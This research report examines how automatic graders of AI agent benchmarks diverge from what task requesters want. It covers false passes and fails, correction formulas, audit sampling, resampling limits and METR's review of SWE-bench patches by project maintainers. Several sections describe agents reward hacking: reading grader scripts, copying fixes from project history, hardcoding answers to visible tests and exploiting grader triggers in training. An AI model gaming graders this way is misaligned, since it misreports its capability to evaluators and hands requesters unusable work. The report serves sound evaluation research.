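# Measuring how far agent graders diverge from what task requesters actually want

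## What agent graders check and what requesters want

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to run commands, edit files, or click and type in a browser. People use agents to fix bugs, fill in forms and prepare documents. Researchers measure how often agents succeed at such work using benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks. An automatic grader decides whether each attempt succeeded. The requester is the person or organisation that sets a task and wants its result. The grader's verdict on a finished task can differ from the requester's, and the more often it does, the weaker a benchmark score is as evidence of useful work.

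An agent attempts a task in a loop. In *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the agent operates a computer through its screen. It receives a written instruction and a picture of the screen, returns an action such as a click or a keystroke, and receives the new screen. It continues until it declares the task finished or impossible, or reaches a step limit (15 in the paper's experiments). A coding agent goes through much the same loop with a command line instead of a screen. The full record of messages, commands and results is called the trajectory, or transcript.

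An agent's final report may not match what it did. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends by saying it has booked a flight. The outcome, however, is whether a reservation exists in the database.

The pass rate, which benchmarks usually report, is the share of attempts that the grader accepts. The true completion rate is the share that gives requesters what they wanted, judged by a stated human standard. Two kinds of error make these rates differ. A false pass occurs when the grader accepts work that the requester would reject, and a false fail is the reverse.

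*OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical false pass. A task asks for the shortest walking route, but the grader checks only the waypoints, the places the route runs through. An agent could submit a driving route and pass, even though the requester, who meant to walk, would have no use for it.

### Tests from a merged code change

Most coding benchmarks take their graders from the history of real software. On GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, a user reports a bug or asks for a feature in an "issue". A developer responds with a "pull request", a proposed change to the code, and the project's maintainers merge the change if they are satisfied with it. The pull request often includes tests, short pieces of code that run part of the program and check the result.

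Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned this history into tasks in *SWE-bench*. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests with and without the human fix and kept only the candidates where the fix made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks. In each task, the agent receives the issue text and the code from before the fix, but not the tests.

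Two groups of tests grade the result. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) uses R for the project before the fix and X* for the human fix, which researchers call the gold patch. A fail-to-pass test fails on R and passes on R ∘ X*, the project with the fix applied. A pass-to-pass test passes on both and checks that a patch hasn't broken features that already worked. The grader applies the agent's patch to R, runs both groups, and accepts the patch only if every test passes.

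In about 60% of SWE-bench tasks, only one fail-to-pass test checks whether the agent has solved the issue. Across all tasks, a median of 51 other tests check that nothing else broke. One test can be enough, as in a task from SymPy, a mathematics library, where the issue reports that a function crashes on one expression. The test calls the function on that expression and checks the answer.

In some tasks, the tests match the text less closely. In *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), OpenAI describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three reviewing each task. OpenAI and the SWE-bench team discarded any task in which at least one reviewer saw a serious problem, and drew the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the rest. This set was the standard measure of coding agents for about a year and a half. OpenAI then stopped reporting scores on it, partly because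 of faulty tests, as it explains in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI recommended *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) instead. It has 1,865 larger tasks from 41 projects: 731 public, 858 held back to check for overfitting, and 276 from startups' private code. The human fixes average 107 changed lines, against 33 in SWE-bench. Human writers rewrote each task description, added a list of requirements and, where it mattered, named the functions and classes that the tests use. Annotators also removed fail-to-pass tests that were too broad or irrelevant to the task.

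### Scripts that inspect the machine

A computer-use task seldom comes with tests, so whoever writes the task also has to write a check for it. OSWorld has 369 tasks on an Ubuntu desktop, with applications such as a browser, an email program and an office suite. For each task, Xie and colleagues prepared a virtual machine (a simulated computer that can return to a saved state), often partway through some work, with files already open. After the agent's attempt, software saves or reopens files where necessary, collects the evidence and runs a script written for that task. If the instruction is to delete Amazon's cookies, the script checks the browser's stored cookies for any from Amazon. Writing graders of this kind takes a lot of manual work, since the 369 tasks needed 134 different evaluation functions.

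The script checks the machine's final state. Epoch AI, a research group that runs and reviews benchmarks, points out that an agent is not penalized for reaching the target state through unexpected or unintended actions. This is a sensible default, since there are many ways to delete a cookie and most people do not mind which one the agent picks. But it also means that the script cannot detect when the agent took a route the requester would have objected to.

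XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group behind OSWorld, repaired faulty tasks in the benchmark and announced the result in *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025). In June 2026 it released OSWorld 2.0, a separate set of 108 tasks. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with roughly two minutes in the original OSWorld. In a typical task, the agent has to file an expense claim, which involves reading the rules, matching receipts in an email account to bank charges, filling in an old-fashioned web form and responding to a message that arrives halfway through.

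Yuan and colleagues grade each task's final state against 27 checkpoints on average. The strict score counts a task only if every checkpoint passes, and a partial score gives credit for the checkpoints met. The strict score makes it harder for a flawed result to pass, but one badly written checkpoint is enough to fail work that the requester would have been happy with.

### Model judges

Scripts cannot check some results, such as whether an email suits the occasion or whether an edited photograph looks as the user asked. For these, evaluators use a model judge, a language model that reads the agent's output or its whole trajectory and decides whether the agent did the task. In the simplest setup, the judge receives only the task and the agent's work. More often it also receives a rubric, a list of criteria that may carry different weights. In Anthropic's example of a customer-service refund,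 the judge assesses whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and based its answer on the policy it had looked up, while a separate script checks that the refund went through.

A model judge is more flexible than a script and can detect things that no one thought to program. For example, it might detect the car symbol in a picture of the finished map when the route was meant for walking. But it can also return different verdicts on the same work. Anthropic advises calibrating judges against human experts and allowing them to answer "Unknown". Yuan and colleagues give judges yes-or-no checklists, test each judge prompt on correct states and on wrong states that look similar, and limit judges to about 12% of the total score and at most half of the score for any one task.

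### Three places where grader and requester part

Divergence can first arise in the task text, which may leave out part of what the requester wants. Suppose the requester asks for "the shortest route past these four addresses" and forgets to mention walking. A driving route then satisfies the text, and a grader built faithfully from that text will accept it. Real requesters leave a lot out because it seems too obvious to write down. Yuan and colleagues describe an agent that uploads a project to a code-hosting site, as instructed, but publishes a secret access key along with it. They report such damage through separate side-effect checks because it may not affect the completion score.

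In coding benchmarks, the tests can include requirements missing from the task description. A user of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, reported that the software ignored a setting called `copy`. The developers decided to retire the setting, and the fail-to-pass test requires a deprecation warning in the exact words they settled on in the pull request discussion. The agent sees neither the discussion nor the test. If it makes the setting work instead, it is rejected. Whether that is a false fail depends on whose wishes count, because the user might be satisfied with the fix, but the maintainers had chosen to retire the setting.

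Even when the task text is complete, a grader may check less than the text specifies, or check something different. Checking too little lets bad work pass, as in the original version of the walking route task, where the instruction specifies walking but the grader doesn't check for it. Checking something different tends to reject good work. OpenAI gives an example from pylint, a tool for analysing Python code, where the issue asks for type information in a diagram. The tests import a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a working solution that uses any other name crashes on import. Anthropic mentions tasks from the evaluation group METR that told agents to reach a stated score, while the grader required them to exceed it. Models that followed the instruction did worse than models that ignored it.

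SWE-Bench Pro adds requirements and function names to its task descriptions, which is a reasonable remedy for this kind of mismatch. However, the writers worked from the tests, so the additions bring the descriptions closer to what the grader checks. If the tests leave out something the maintainers cared about, describing those tests more fully will not add it. Auditors have since examined the tasks in both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro for defects of this sort.

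Third, the text and the check may both be sound, but the agent passes in a way the task forbids or plainly does not intend. An agent asked for the walking route might find the grader's expected waypoints in a file on the machine and copy them into the saved map without planning a route. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards institute NIST, sorts such behaviour into two types. In "solution contamination", the model obtains information that reveals the answer, for instance by looking up a newer version of the code. In "grader gaming", it exploits a gap in the scoring, for instance by switching off the checks inside a program or adding code that works only for the tests.

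Evaluators try to block these routes in advance. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes runs without network access, in which evaluators also delete the project history recorded after the issue because it contains the human fix. Such precautions only block routes that someone has already thought of. In some of its internal tests, Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading history left over from earlier attempts.

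### Cheating and falling short

Cheating, or reward hacking, means raising the score by one of these forbidden or plainly unintended routes. Honest work that falls short is not cheating, but it can produce the same false pass. One agent might leave the map program on its driving setting because it overlooked the word "walking". Another might read the grader's script, see that only the waypoints count, and not bother to change the setting. Because the two saved maps are identical, a script that inspects the final state gives them the same score, and only the trajectory might show which agent cheated.

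Writers differ on what counts as reward hacking. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gives coding agents visible tests that exercise features one at a time and holds back tests that combine them. For a database, the visible tests cover selecting, joining and grouping separately, and a hidden test may need all three in one query. The paper calls the whole difference between the two pass rates the "reward hacking gap". Some of that gap comes from unfinished engineering, where features work alone but fail to share data with one another. Some comes from flagrant cases, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that stores answers to the visible test inputs in a table and compiles nothing. A requester would be right to reject both kinds of program, but only the second is clearly cheating.

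The difference affects which remedy works. Cutting off network access stops an agent from copying a published answer but does not help when an agent misreads instructions. Stronger tests may catch both problems without distinguishing between them.

An agent can also cheat and still produce good code. If it finds the human fix in the project's history and copies it, it submits code that the maintainers have already accepted. That code may be exactly what the requester wanted, but it is not evidence that the agent can fix bugs. A study will count this as a success if it evaluates only the finished code, but not if it audits trajectories.

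### Who stands in for the requester

All of this assumes that someone knows what the requester wants. In a benchmark, the original requester is usually out of reach or never existed, so researchers have to choose a stand-in, such as a project maintainer, an expert in the field or a trained annotator. About 90% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0 come from a small group of annotators who learned the relevant software from tutorials, documentation and practice, then wrote tasks that a user of that software might plausibly set. The developers who screened SWE-bench did not necessarily know the projects beforehand. They could judge whether a test was fair given the issue text, which is easier than judging whether the project would want the code.

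Stand-ins also apply different standards. Anthropic reports that the video-editing company Descript tests its agent on three: "don't break things, do what I asked, and do it well." Studies of graders use a similar range. The most lenient standard requires only that the work meet the literal request, so the saved map needs only to show the shortest walking route. A stricter standard requires that the result work, which rules out a route through a locked park. The strictest requires that the requester would accept the work without corrections, so the route must also be saved where the requester can find it on a phone. The same set of passing attempts will contain more false passes under the strictest standard than under the most lenient, so a false-pass figure means little unless the standard is given with it. Maintainers who review code that has passed its tests usually apply the strictest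 standard, and may reject a patch for its style as well as for a bug.

Even a careful stand-in for the requester has to decide whose interests to represent. Anthropic describes a simulated airline task in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the booking policy. The grader failed the attempt, though in Anthropic's view the agent had found a better solution for the user. A passenger would probably agree that this was a false fail, but the airline, which wrote the policy and would deploy the agent, might well consider the fail correct.

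## How grader errors turn into a wrong success rate

Once a study has decided whose standard to use, each attempt is either satisfactory or unsatisfactory, and the grader either passes or fails it. Three numbers then determine the pass rate: the true completion rate C, the chance a that the grader passes an unsatisfactory attempt, and the chance f that it fails a satisfactory one.

### From error rates to a pass rate

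Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts and half of them are satisfactory, so C = 0.5. The grader has a = 0.3 and f = 0.05. It passes 475 of the 500 satisfactory attempts and also passes 150 of the 500 unsatisfactory ones. The pass rate P is therefore 62.5%, and 150 of the 625 passes, or 24%, are wrong. In general:

P = C(1 − f) + (1 − C)a

C(1 − f) is the share of attempts that are satisfactory and pass, and (1 − C)a is the share that are false passes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives this equation for model judges. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) uses the same error model for graders that supply rewards during training. The equation also applies to test suites and scripts, because it doesn't depend on how the grader reaches its verdict.

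Subtracting C from both sides gives P − C = (1 − C)a − Cf. The pass rate overstates true completion when false passes, (1 − C)a, outnumber false fails, Cf. This happens whenever C is below a/(a + f), about 86% for the grader in the example. An agent that truly completes 95% of its tasks would score slightly too low, at 91.75%. Equal error rates cancel only when C is 0.5.

Grader errors distort the success rate most on hard tasks, because more attempts fail and can be wrongly passed. With the same grader and C = 0.1, the agent gets 95 correct passes and 270 false ones per 1,000 attempts. Its pass rate is 36.5%, and 74% of its passes are wrong. An agent that never succeeded would still have a pass rate of 30%, because the grader passes 30% of failed attempts.

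The errors also shrink the measured differences between agents. They multiply any difference in the true completion rate C by 1 − a − f, which is 0.65 here, so two agents with true completion rates of 50% and 10% have pass rates 26 points apart instead of 40.

Which error is more common depends on the grader. In the 58 studies that Gupta and Joshi review, programs that compare a final answer with an answer key mostly err by rejecting correct answers, while test suites and model judges mostly err by accepting wrong ones. There are exceptions in both directions. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) found 28 defects in the graders of their own coding benchmark, of which 24 rejected correct work and two accepted wrong work. These counts are weak evidence about whether f is larger than a, because one defect might affect every attempt at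 a task and another only a rare case.

### Correcting a pass rate

If a and f are known, the equation can be solved for C:

C = (P − a) / (1 − a − f)

For a pass rate of 36.5%, the formula gives 0.065/0.65, or the true success rate of 10%. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. To use it on a grader, researchers ask people to label a sample of attempts and count how often the grader's verdict differs from theirs.

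The correction assumes that the human labels are right and that the error rates in the labelled sample also hold for the attempts used to calculate P. It also requires 1 − a − f to be above zero. At zero, the grader passes good and bad work equally often, so its verdicts give no information about C.

Even when these conditions hold, chance can push P below a and make the estimate negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the formula to a model that matches up comments in reviews of scientific papers, and sets negative estimates to zero. It estimates the model's false-match rate at 3.2% from 164 labelled pairs, so any observed rate below 3.2% gives an estimate of zero.

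The correction also widens the margin of error, since a and f are themselves estimates. Lee and colleagues give the variance as approximately:

[P(1 − P)/n + (1 − C)²a(1 − a)/m₀ + C²f(1 − f)/m₁] / (1 − a − f)²

Here n is the number of graded attempts, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of unsatisfactory and satisfactory attempts in the labelled sample. Take the first example with 500 graded attempts and 50 labelled attempts of each kind. The uncorrected pass rate is 62.5%, give or take 4 points. The corrected rate is 50%, give or take 13. The uncorrected figure looks more precise, but its interval excludes the true value. (Lee and colleagues add small adjustments for small samples.)

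The assumption most likely to fail is that error rates carry over from one agent to another. Suppose agent A has C = 0.5 and the grader makes errors at its usual rates on A's work, so A passes 62.5% of the time. Agent B is slightly worse, with C = 0.45, but its bad work is more convincing and the grader passes half of it, which gives B a pass rate of 70.25%. Correcting B's score with the error rates for A gives 62%. The correction therefore widens B's apparent lead from 8 points to 12, when B is really 5 points behind.

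*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a reversal of this kind in real data. On biology questions from an exam-style benchmark, one judge's value of 1 − a − f was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. A comparison that used shared error rates on these questions confidently ranked the better model lower. Fiedler advises checking error rates separately for each model, which requires many of the labels that sharing would avoid.

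Stronger models can also be harder to grade. Gupta and Joshi cite work by Zhou and colleagues in which a judge with no reference answer accepted 32% of incorrect answers from a weak model and 83% from a strong one. The same judge rejected 49% of correct answers on the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% on the easiest. The equation for P still holds for a mixed set of tasks if a and f are averages over that set, but averages from an easier set or from last year's agent may be badly off.

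### Three meanings of "false positive rate"

Writers have used "false positive rate" to mean the number of false passes divided by any of three different totals.

| False passes as a share of | Formula | When C = 0.5 | When C = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| all attempts | (1 − C)a | 15% | 27% |
| unsatisfactory attempts | a | 30% | 30% |
| passing attempts | (1 − C)a / P | 24% | 74% |

Statisticians normally reserve the term "false positive rate" for a, the share of unsatisfactory attempts that pass. Leaderboard readers usually want the share of passing attempts that are unsatisfactory, which can be very different.

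Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, use the term in both senses. Most of their figures are shares of failed attempts, but they also report a rate of about 0.27 that is a share of accepted work. They rejected 8 of 30 attempts that another benchmark's annotators had labelled successful.

Their results for WebVoyager, a set of web-browsing tasks with a model judge, show how much the choice matters. The reference verdicts came from the researchers' own model-based verifier, so the figures measure disagreement between two automatic graders. WebVoyager's judge passed 60% of the failed attempts by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft model, and 72% of those by GPT-5. The judge was therefore less reliable on GPT-5's failures, but a GPT-5 pass was much more likely to be right because GPT-5 failed less often. The reference completion rates were 37.9%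 for Fara-7B and 71.0% for GPT-5, and the judge's pass rates were 74.6% and 90.6%. False passes made up 0.621 × 0.60 = 37% of Fara-7B's attempts and half of its passes, compared with 0.29 × 0.72 = 21% of GPT-5's attempts and 23% of its passes.

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) gives different names to rates with different denominators. A deliberately faulty arithmetic grader passed 83% of the wrong answers, but these false passes made up only 50% of all answers in the test set, because 80 of every 200 answers were correct.

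Missing verdicts can change a rate just as much. *TeamBench* (2026) tests teams of agents in which one agent checks another's work. The checking agents' false-accept rate is 49.4% among cases with a verdict, but falls to 22.3% when the denominator also includes the 942 cases without one.

False fails need the same care. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that 10.7% of the failing verdicts its auditors checked had rejected acceptable work. This is a share of fails, and the share of satisfactory work rejected can be much higher. If a grader passes 20% of an agent's attempts, all correctly, and 10.7% of its fails are wrong, then C is 28.6% and the grader has failed 30% of the satisfactory work.

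### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

Many studies report how often a grader agrees with human labels. When most attempts succeed, even a poor grader can have a high agreement rate. If humans label 90% of attempts satisfactory, a grader that passes every attempt agrees with them 90% of the time.

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if the grader and the humans kept their overall pass rates but gave verdicts independently of each other. With two possible verdicts, pₑ = PC + (1 − P)(1 − C). For the judge that passes everything, P = 1 and C = 0.9, so pₑ is 0.9. Observed agreement is also 0.9, so kappa is 0.

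The GPT-5 runs on WebVoyager come close to this case. The two graders agreed on 78% of attempts, but with pass rates of 90.6% and 71.0%, they would agree on 67% by chance, so kappa is only 0.33.

Kappa changes with the success rate even when the grader's error rates stay the same. With a = 0.3 and f = 0.05, kappa is 0.65 when half the attempts are satisfactory and 0.30 when a tenth are. A lower kappa on a harder benchmark is therefore weak evidence of a worse grader. Kappa also combines false passes and false fails into one number, so it cannot show whether a score is too high or too low.

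The measure 1 − a − f, also called Youden's J, avoids the first problem. *VerifierBench* (2026) calculates a version of it for each task and uses the average as its main score for automatically written graders. A grader that always gives the same verdict scores 0, and a perfect one scores 100. Because a and f each have their own denominator, the mix of good and bad attempts does not affect the result. The measure still combines the two errors into one number, so researchers who want to correct a pass rate have to report a and f separately.

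### Auditing a sample

People can seldom review every attempt, so most studies review a sample. Let w be the share of passing attempts that are wrong and v the share of failing attempts that are in fact satisfactory. Random samples from the passes and the fails give estimates of both, and then:

C = P(1 − w) + (1 − P)v

This method does not require error rates from another agent or benchmark to apply, since both samples come from the attempts in question. In the first example, w is 24% and v is 6.7%, which gives 47.5% + 2.5% = 50%. A study that reviews only passing attempts would find the 47.5%, which is a lower bound on C because it leaves out any good work among the fails.

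Small audits leave wide margins. If reviewers reject 12 of 50 randomly chosen passes, the estimate of w is 24%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 14% to 37%. With 48 rejections out of 200, it runs from 19% to 30%. These are Wilson intervals, which for an observed share p in a sample of n are:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The simpler textbook interval, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), works poorly for small samples and shrinks to zero width when an audit finds no errors.

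These calculations assume that the sampled attempts are independent, but repeated attempts at one task are not, because a badly written test will misjudge many of them in the same way. Gupta and Joshi cite Xin, who found a correlation of 0.53 between a grader's failures across eight attempts at the same mathematics problem, though the problem's difficulty may explain part of the correlation. At that level, eight attempts carry about as much information as 8/(1 + 7 × 0.53), or 1.7, independent ones. An auditor with time for 50 reviews therefore learns more from one attempt at each of 50 tasks than from eight attempts at each of six tasks.

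The rate of wrong passes may be above zero even when an audit finds none. If the true share of wrong passes is w, the chance of finding none in n random checks is (1 − w)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit for w of about 3/n, so 50 checks that find no wrong passes are compatible with a rate of up to 6%.

In *CUA-Universe*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) had people check 480 computer-use runs that a model judge had accepted. They found no outright failures and five partial successes. Under the rule, the upper limit on the rate of outright failures is about 0.6% over an equal mix of the 16 applications, and 10% for any single application, since each had 30 runs. The rule applies only to random samples, so it doesn't cover Ray's result. Ray's stricter graders passed none of the wrong answers in the main tests, but a generator of adversarial cases produced those answers, and Ray notes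 that the zero holds only for those cases.

#### Looking where errors are likely

Reviewers can save effort by focusing on attempts where two graders disagree. Suppose a benchmark passes 1,000 attempts, and a second grader accepts 900 of them and rejects the other 100. Reviewers check 50 from each group and find two wrong passes among the agreed cases and 30 among the disputed ones. That is 32 wrong out of 100, but disputed cases make up half the sample and only a tenth of all passes. Weighting each group by its real size gives an estimated error rate among passes of 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 60% = 9.6%. Shi and colleagues sampled equal numbers of accepted and rejected runs and reweighted in the same way to estimate judge-human agreement at 97.0%.

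Most of the uncertainty in the 9.6% comes from the group where both graders agreed, because that group represents 900 attempts and reviewers found only two errors in it. If reviewers had skipped it, they would have missed every error that both graders made. Shared errors are common among model judges. Gupta and Joshi cite Kohli's finding that a panel of nine leading models provided about as much information as two independent votes.

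#### When the auditor makes mistakes

An auditor is also a grader, so the same equation applies. If a share w of the passes are wrong, and the auditor catches a share s of those and wrongly flags a share h of the correct ones, the share of passes it reports as wrong is sw + h(1 − w).

A judge that misses many defects reports too low a defect rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a model judge that monitored agents handling customer transactions and recognised only about a fifth of the known types of defect. If it also caught about a fifth of individual defects, a reported defect rate of 10% would imply a true rate of between 29% and 56%, depending on how often it raised false alarms. The paper offers this range as an illustration, because recognising types of defect is not the same as catching individual cases. It concludes more firmly that a reported rate near zero from such a judge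 is almost no evidence that defects are rare.

False alarms matter most when the problem is rare. If 2% of passes are wrong, an auditor that catches 90% of them and raises a false alarm on 5% of the right ones will report a rate of 6.7%. Audits that use a model to search transcripts for cheating are particularly at risk, since most attempts may be honest.

Human auditors also miss failures. Annotators in the study by Rosset and colleagues changed 16.6% of their verdicts after reading a model verifier's reasoning, nearly always from success to failure. Some may have deferred to the model, but the researchers attribute the changes to failures the annotators had overlooked. Reviewers can also be too strict, so some studies have expert reviewers judge human-written patches too and normalise by the result.

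### Why selection widens the gap

Developers often let an agent try a task repeatedly and keep the first result the grader accepts, a method researchers call resampling. This raises the pass rate quickly, but the true completion rate soon stops rising with it.

Take a task on which each attempt has a 10% chance of being satisfactory, with the same grader as before. Each attempt has a 9.5% chance of a correct pass and a 27% chance of a false pass. After a rejection, the agent tries again with the same odds. Whenever an acceptance comes, the chance that it is right is 9.5/36.5, or 26%. With five attempts, the agent gets something accepted 90% of the time and has a satisfactory result 23% of the time. With unlimited attempts, the figures are 100% and 26%. For a task with success chance c, the limit is the share of passes that are right:

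c(1 − f) / [c(1 − f) + (1 − c)a]

More computing power cannot change the limit. If a is zero, as with a sound proof checker and a correctly stated theorem, the limit is 100%, and false fails only lead to extra attempts.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested this on two sets of short Python exercises. The exercises' original tests served as the grader, and much larger test suites determined whether accepted programs were correct. Weaker models produced false passes more often. Even with unlimited retries, several could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, the strongest model in the study. The models are old, but the limit follows from the arithmetic and applies to any agent whose attempts are independent. An agent that learns from each rejection can improve its odds, though it may also learn which errors get past the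 grader.

In practice, tasks differ in difficulty, which makes acceptances on later attempts less trustworthy. Stroebl and colleagues model the tasks given to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, as 58% easy ones, which it solves 87% of the time, and 42% hard ones, which it solves 13% of the time. The grader passes all correct programs and a quarter of wrong ones. These figures imply that 16% of acceptances are wrong on the first attempt, 42% on the second and 58% on the third, because the easy tasks usually pass early and leave mostly hard ones. With unlimited retries, every task eventually passes, but only 72% of the accepted programs are correct, compared with 84% when each task gets a single attempt.

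A wrong result may also do more harm than a missing one. Stroebl and colleagues tested a case where the harm of a false pass was four times the benefit of a correct result. Even with free computing, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined. When the harm was set high enough, the best number was zero.

#### Training against the grader

Training can change a, although resampling leaves it unchanged for any given kind of attempt. In reinforcement learning, the grader's verdict serves as a reward, and the model becomes more likely to repeat whatever was rewarded. An unsatisfactory attempt receives an average reward of a and a satisfactory one receives 1 − f, so the difference that drives learning is 1 − a − f. Random errors mostly slow learning down, but if the errors depend on something the model can produce at will, it can learn to produce that instead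 of good work.

Ray shows the effect without training a language model. A simple search program kept and altered the answer templates that earned the highest reward from a faulty arithmetic grader. Its final answers received an average reward of 0.967, but a stricter grader accepted only 15.4% of them. When the search used the stricter grader for its reward, both figures were 76.2%.

Gupta and Joshi review experiments showing that the same can happen to language models. Egashira and colleagues trained a model on arithmetic with a grader that passed any answer containing the word "python". The model's final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound grader. When the word triggered a pass only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. Zhang trained a model on programming exercises with naturally weak tests. These inflated the reward by about 8 points, but false passes did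 not become more common over 800 training steps, and accuracy on held-out tests hardly changed.

So the effect of a flaw in the grader grows under training only if the model finds the flaw and can exploit it reliably. Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and short programs, and Gupta and Joshi found no studies of training against the graders used for long agent tasks. They recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training, because a value of *a* measured before training may not describe the finished agent.

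## Expert review of code that passed the tests

The most direct way to find false passes is to ask qualified reviewers whether they would accept work that passed the tests. METR has done this for code twice. In the first, small study, published as a *Research Update* in August 2025, an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, mostly from the JavaScript library stdlib-js. One task asked for a function that splits text into visible characters, counting an emoji built from several codes as one. The original developers had spent between 20 minutes and four hours on each task, with an average of 1.3 hours.

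The agent passed the developers' own tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 points. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its changes, at most one per task, and judged that none was ready to merge. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests, so the review is weak evidence that the success rate falls from 38% to zero. Even though all four were rejected, the true share of passing changes that are acceptable could be as high as 53%.

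All four of those changes lacked adequate tests of their own, three had documentation problems, three had formatting or typing errors, and two had other quality problems. One got the core function wrong even though it had passed the tests. Every change that METR reviewed had at least three kinds of defect, so none would have been acceptable even without the requirement to include tests.

METR estimated that a person would need about 26 minutes to make a passing change mergeable, a third of the time the original developer took for the whole task. Over all 15 changes, the estimate was 42 minutes. These figures are rough. METR staff, who were not the projects' maintainers, estimated them by comparing the agent's code with the human version.

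### Putting the question to maintainers

In March 2026, METR published a much larger study in which four maintainers reviewed patches. Two were from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx (a documentation generator), and one from pytest (a testing tool). These three projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from Epoch AI's earlier runs of five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. The models' pass rates on these 95 tasks were close to those on the full benchmark, so the sample does not look unusually hard or easy.

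The maintainers reviewed 296 agent patches, of which 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. METR used the failed patches to look for false fails. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches.

METR tried to make the work resemble ordinary code review. It loaded each patch into a private GitHub copy of the project, restored to its state at the time of the issue. The maintainer then accepted the patch or requested changes, gave the main reason for any rejection, and estimated how close the patch was to being mergeable, from 0 to 100%. METR paid maintainers by the hour, with a bonus for reviews that other maintainers rated highly. It also deleted stray debugging files from the agents' patches, because nobody had told the agents to clean up.

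The maintainers knew that people had written some of the patches, but not which ones. They may have guessed from agents' recognisable habits, or from remembering code that the project merged years ago. They also saw several patches for the same issue, which could have made them more impatient or more forgiving over time. METR kept patches for the same issue in separate batches and found no sign that maintainers judged later batches more harshly or leniently.

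### Human patches as a yardstick

A maintainer can reject a patch because it is bad, or because the maintainer is strict, lacks context or disagrees with a colleague about style. The 47 human patches, which METR drew at random, give an idea of how much rejection is due to the reviewers rather than the patches. The projects had already merged all 47, and all of them pass the tests, but the maintainers accepted only about 68%.

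Most of the rejected human patches were close to mergeable. Maintainers estimated that the average human patch was 90% of the way there, and that about 85% of the patches were at least 80% of the way. METR takes this as evidence that personal judgment affects whether a nearly finished patch gets merged.

To allow for this strictness, METR divides each model's merge rate by 0.68. If maintainers would merge a model's patch on 34% of tasks, the model's normalised rate is 34/68, or 50%. METR does not adjust the pass rate, because the human patches always pass the tests. If an agent's patch failed the tests, METR counts it as rejected without having it reviewed.

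Averaged over the five models, the pass rate exceeds the merge rate by 34.9 percentage points before normalisation and by 24.2 points after it. These two gaps also determine the averages behind them. If P is the average pass rate and M the average merge rate, then:

P − M = 34.9 and P − M/0.68 = 24.2

Subtracting one from the other gives M ≈ 23% and P ≈ 58%.

| | Before normalisation | After normalisation |
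|---|---|---|
| Average pass rate | 58% | 58% |
| Average merge rate | 23% | 33% |
| Gap | 34.9 points | 24.2 points |
| Share of passing patches that fall short | 60% | 42% |

METR summarises the last figure as "roughly half". The 60% is the raw result of the review and measures how often these maintainers would turn down a patch that passed. The 42% measures how much worse the agents' passing patches fared than human patches that also passed.

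Dividing by 0.68 treats the maintainers as a grader with f = 0.32 and a = 0, which rejects about a third of good patches and never accepts a bad one. The second assumption favours the agents. If the maintainers also accepted one bad patch in ten, the share of passing patches that were good enough would be 51% instead of 58%. But if the maintainers recognised some of the human patches and accepted them for that reason, the 68% baseline is too high and the normalised gap is too large.

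The baseline also comes from a small sample, with 32 acceptances out of 47, which gives a 95% interval of 54% to 80%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The normalised gap would be about 15 points with a baseline of 54% and about 29 points with a baseline of 80%. There is a gap either way, but its size is less certain than the published standard error of 2.7 points suggests.

Counting all test failures as rejections could also exaggerate the gap. Among 31 failing patches covering 27 issues, METR found one issue where the tests had rejected work that a maintainer would merge. If that rate of one in 27, or 3.7%, applied to all failing patches, the average merge rate before normalisation would rise by 1.6 points. However, these patches came from a pilot and a later check, not from a random sample. Even in a random sample, one case in 27 would be compatible with a true rate of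 18%, which would add nearly 8 points. OpenAI's inspection of the benchmark also found tests that reject valid fixes, so a rate above 3.7% would not be surprising.

METR's 3.7% figure makes it possible to calculate the tests' error rates against the maintainers' unadjusted verdicts. The tests passed about 46% of the patches that maintainers would not merge and failed about 6% of those they would. False passes far outnumber false fails on these tasks, so the pass rate greatly overestimates the share of patches that maintainers would merge.

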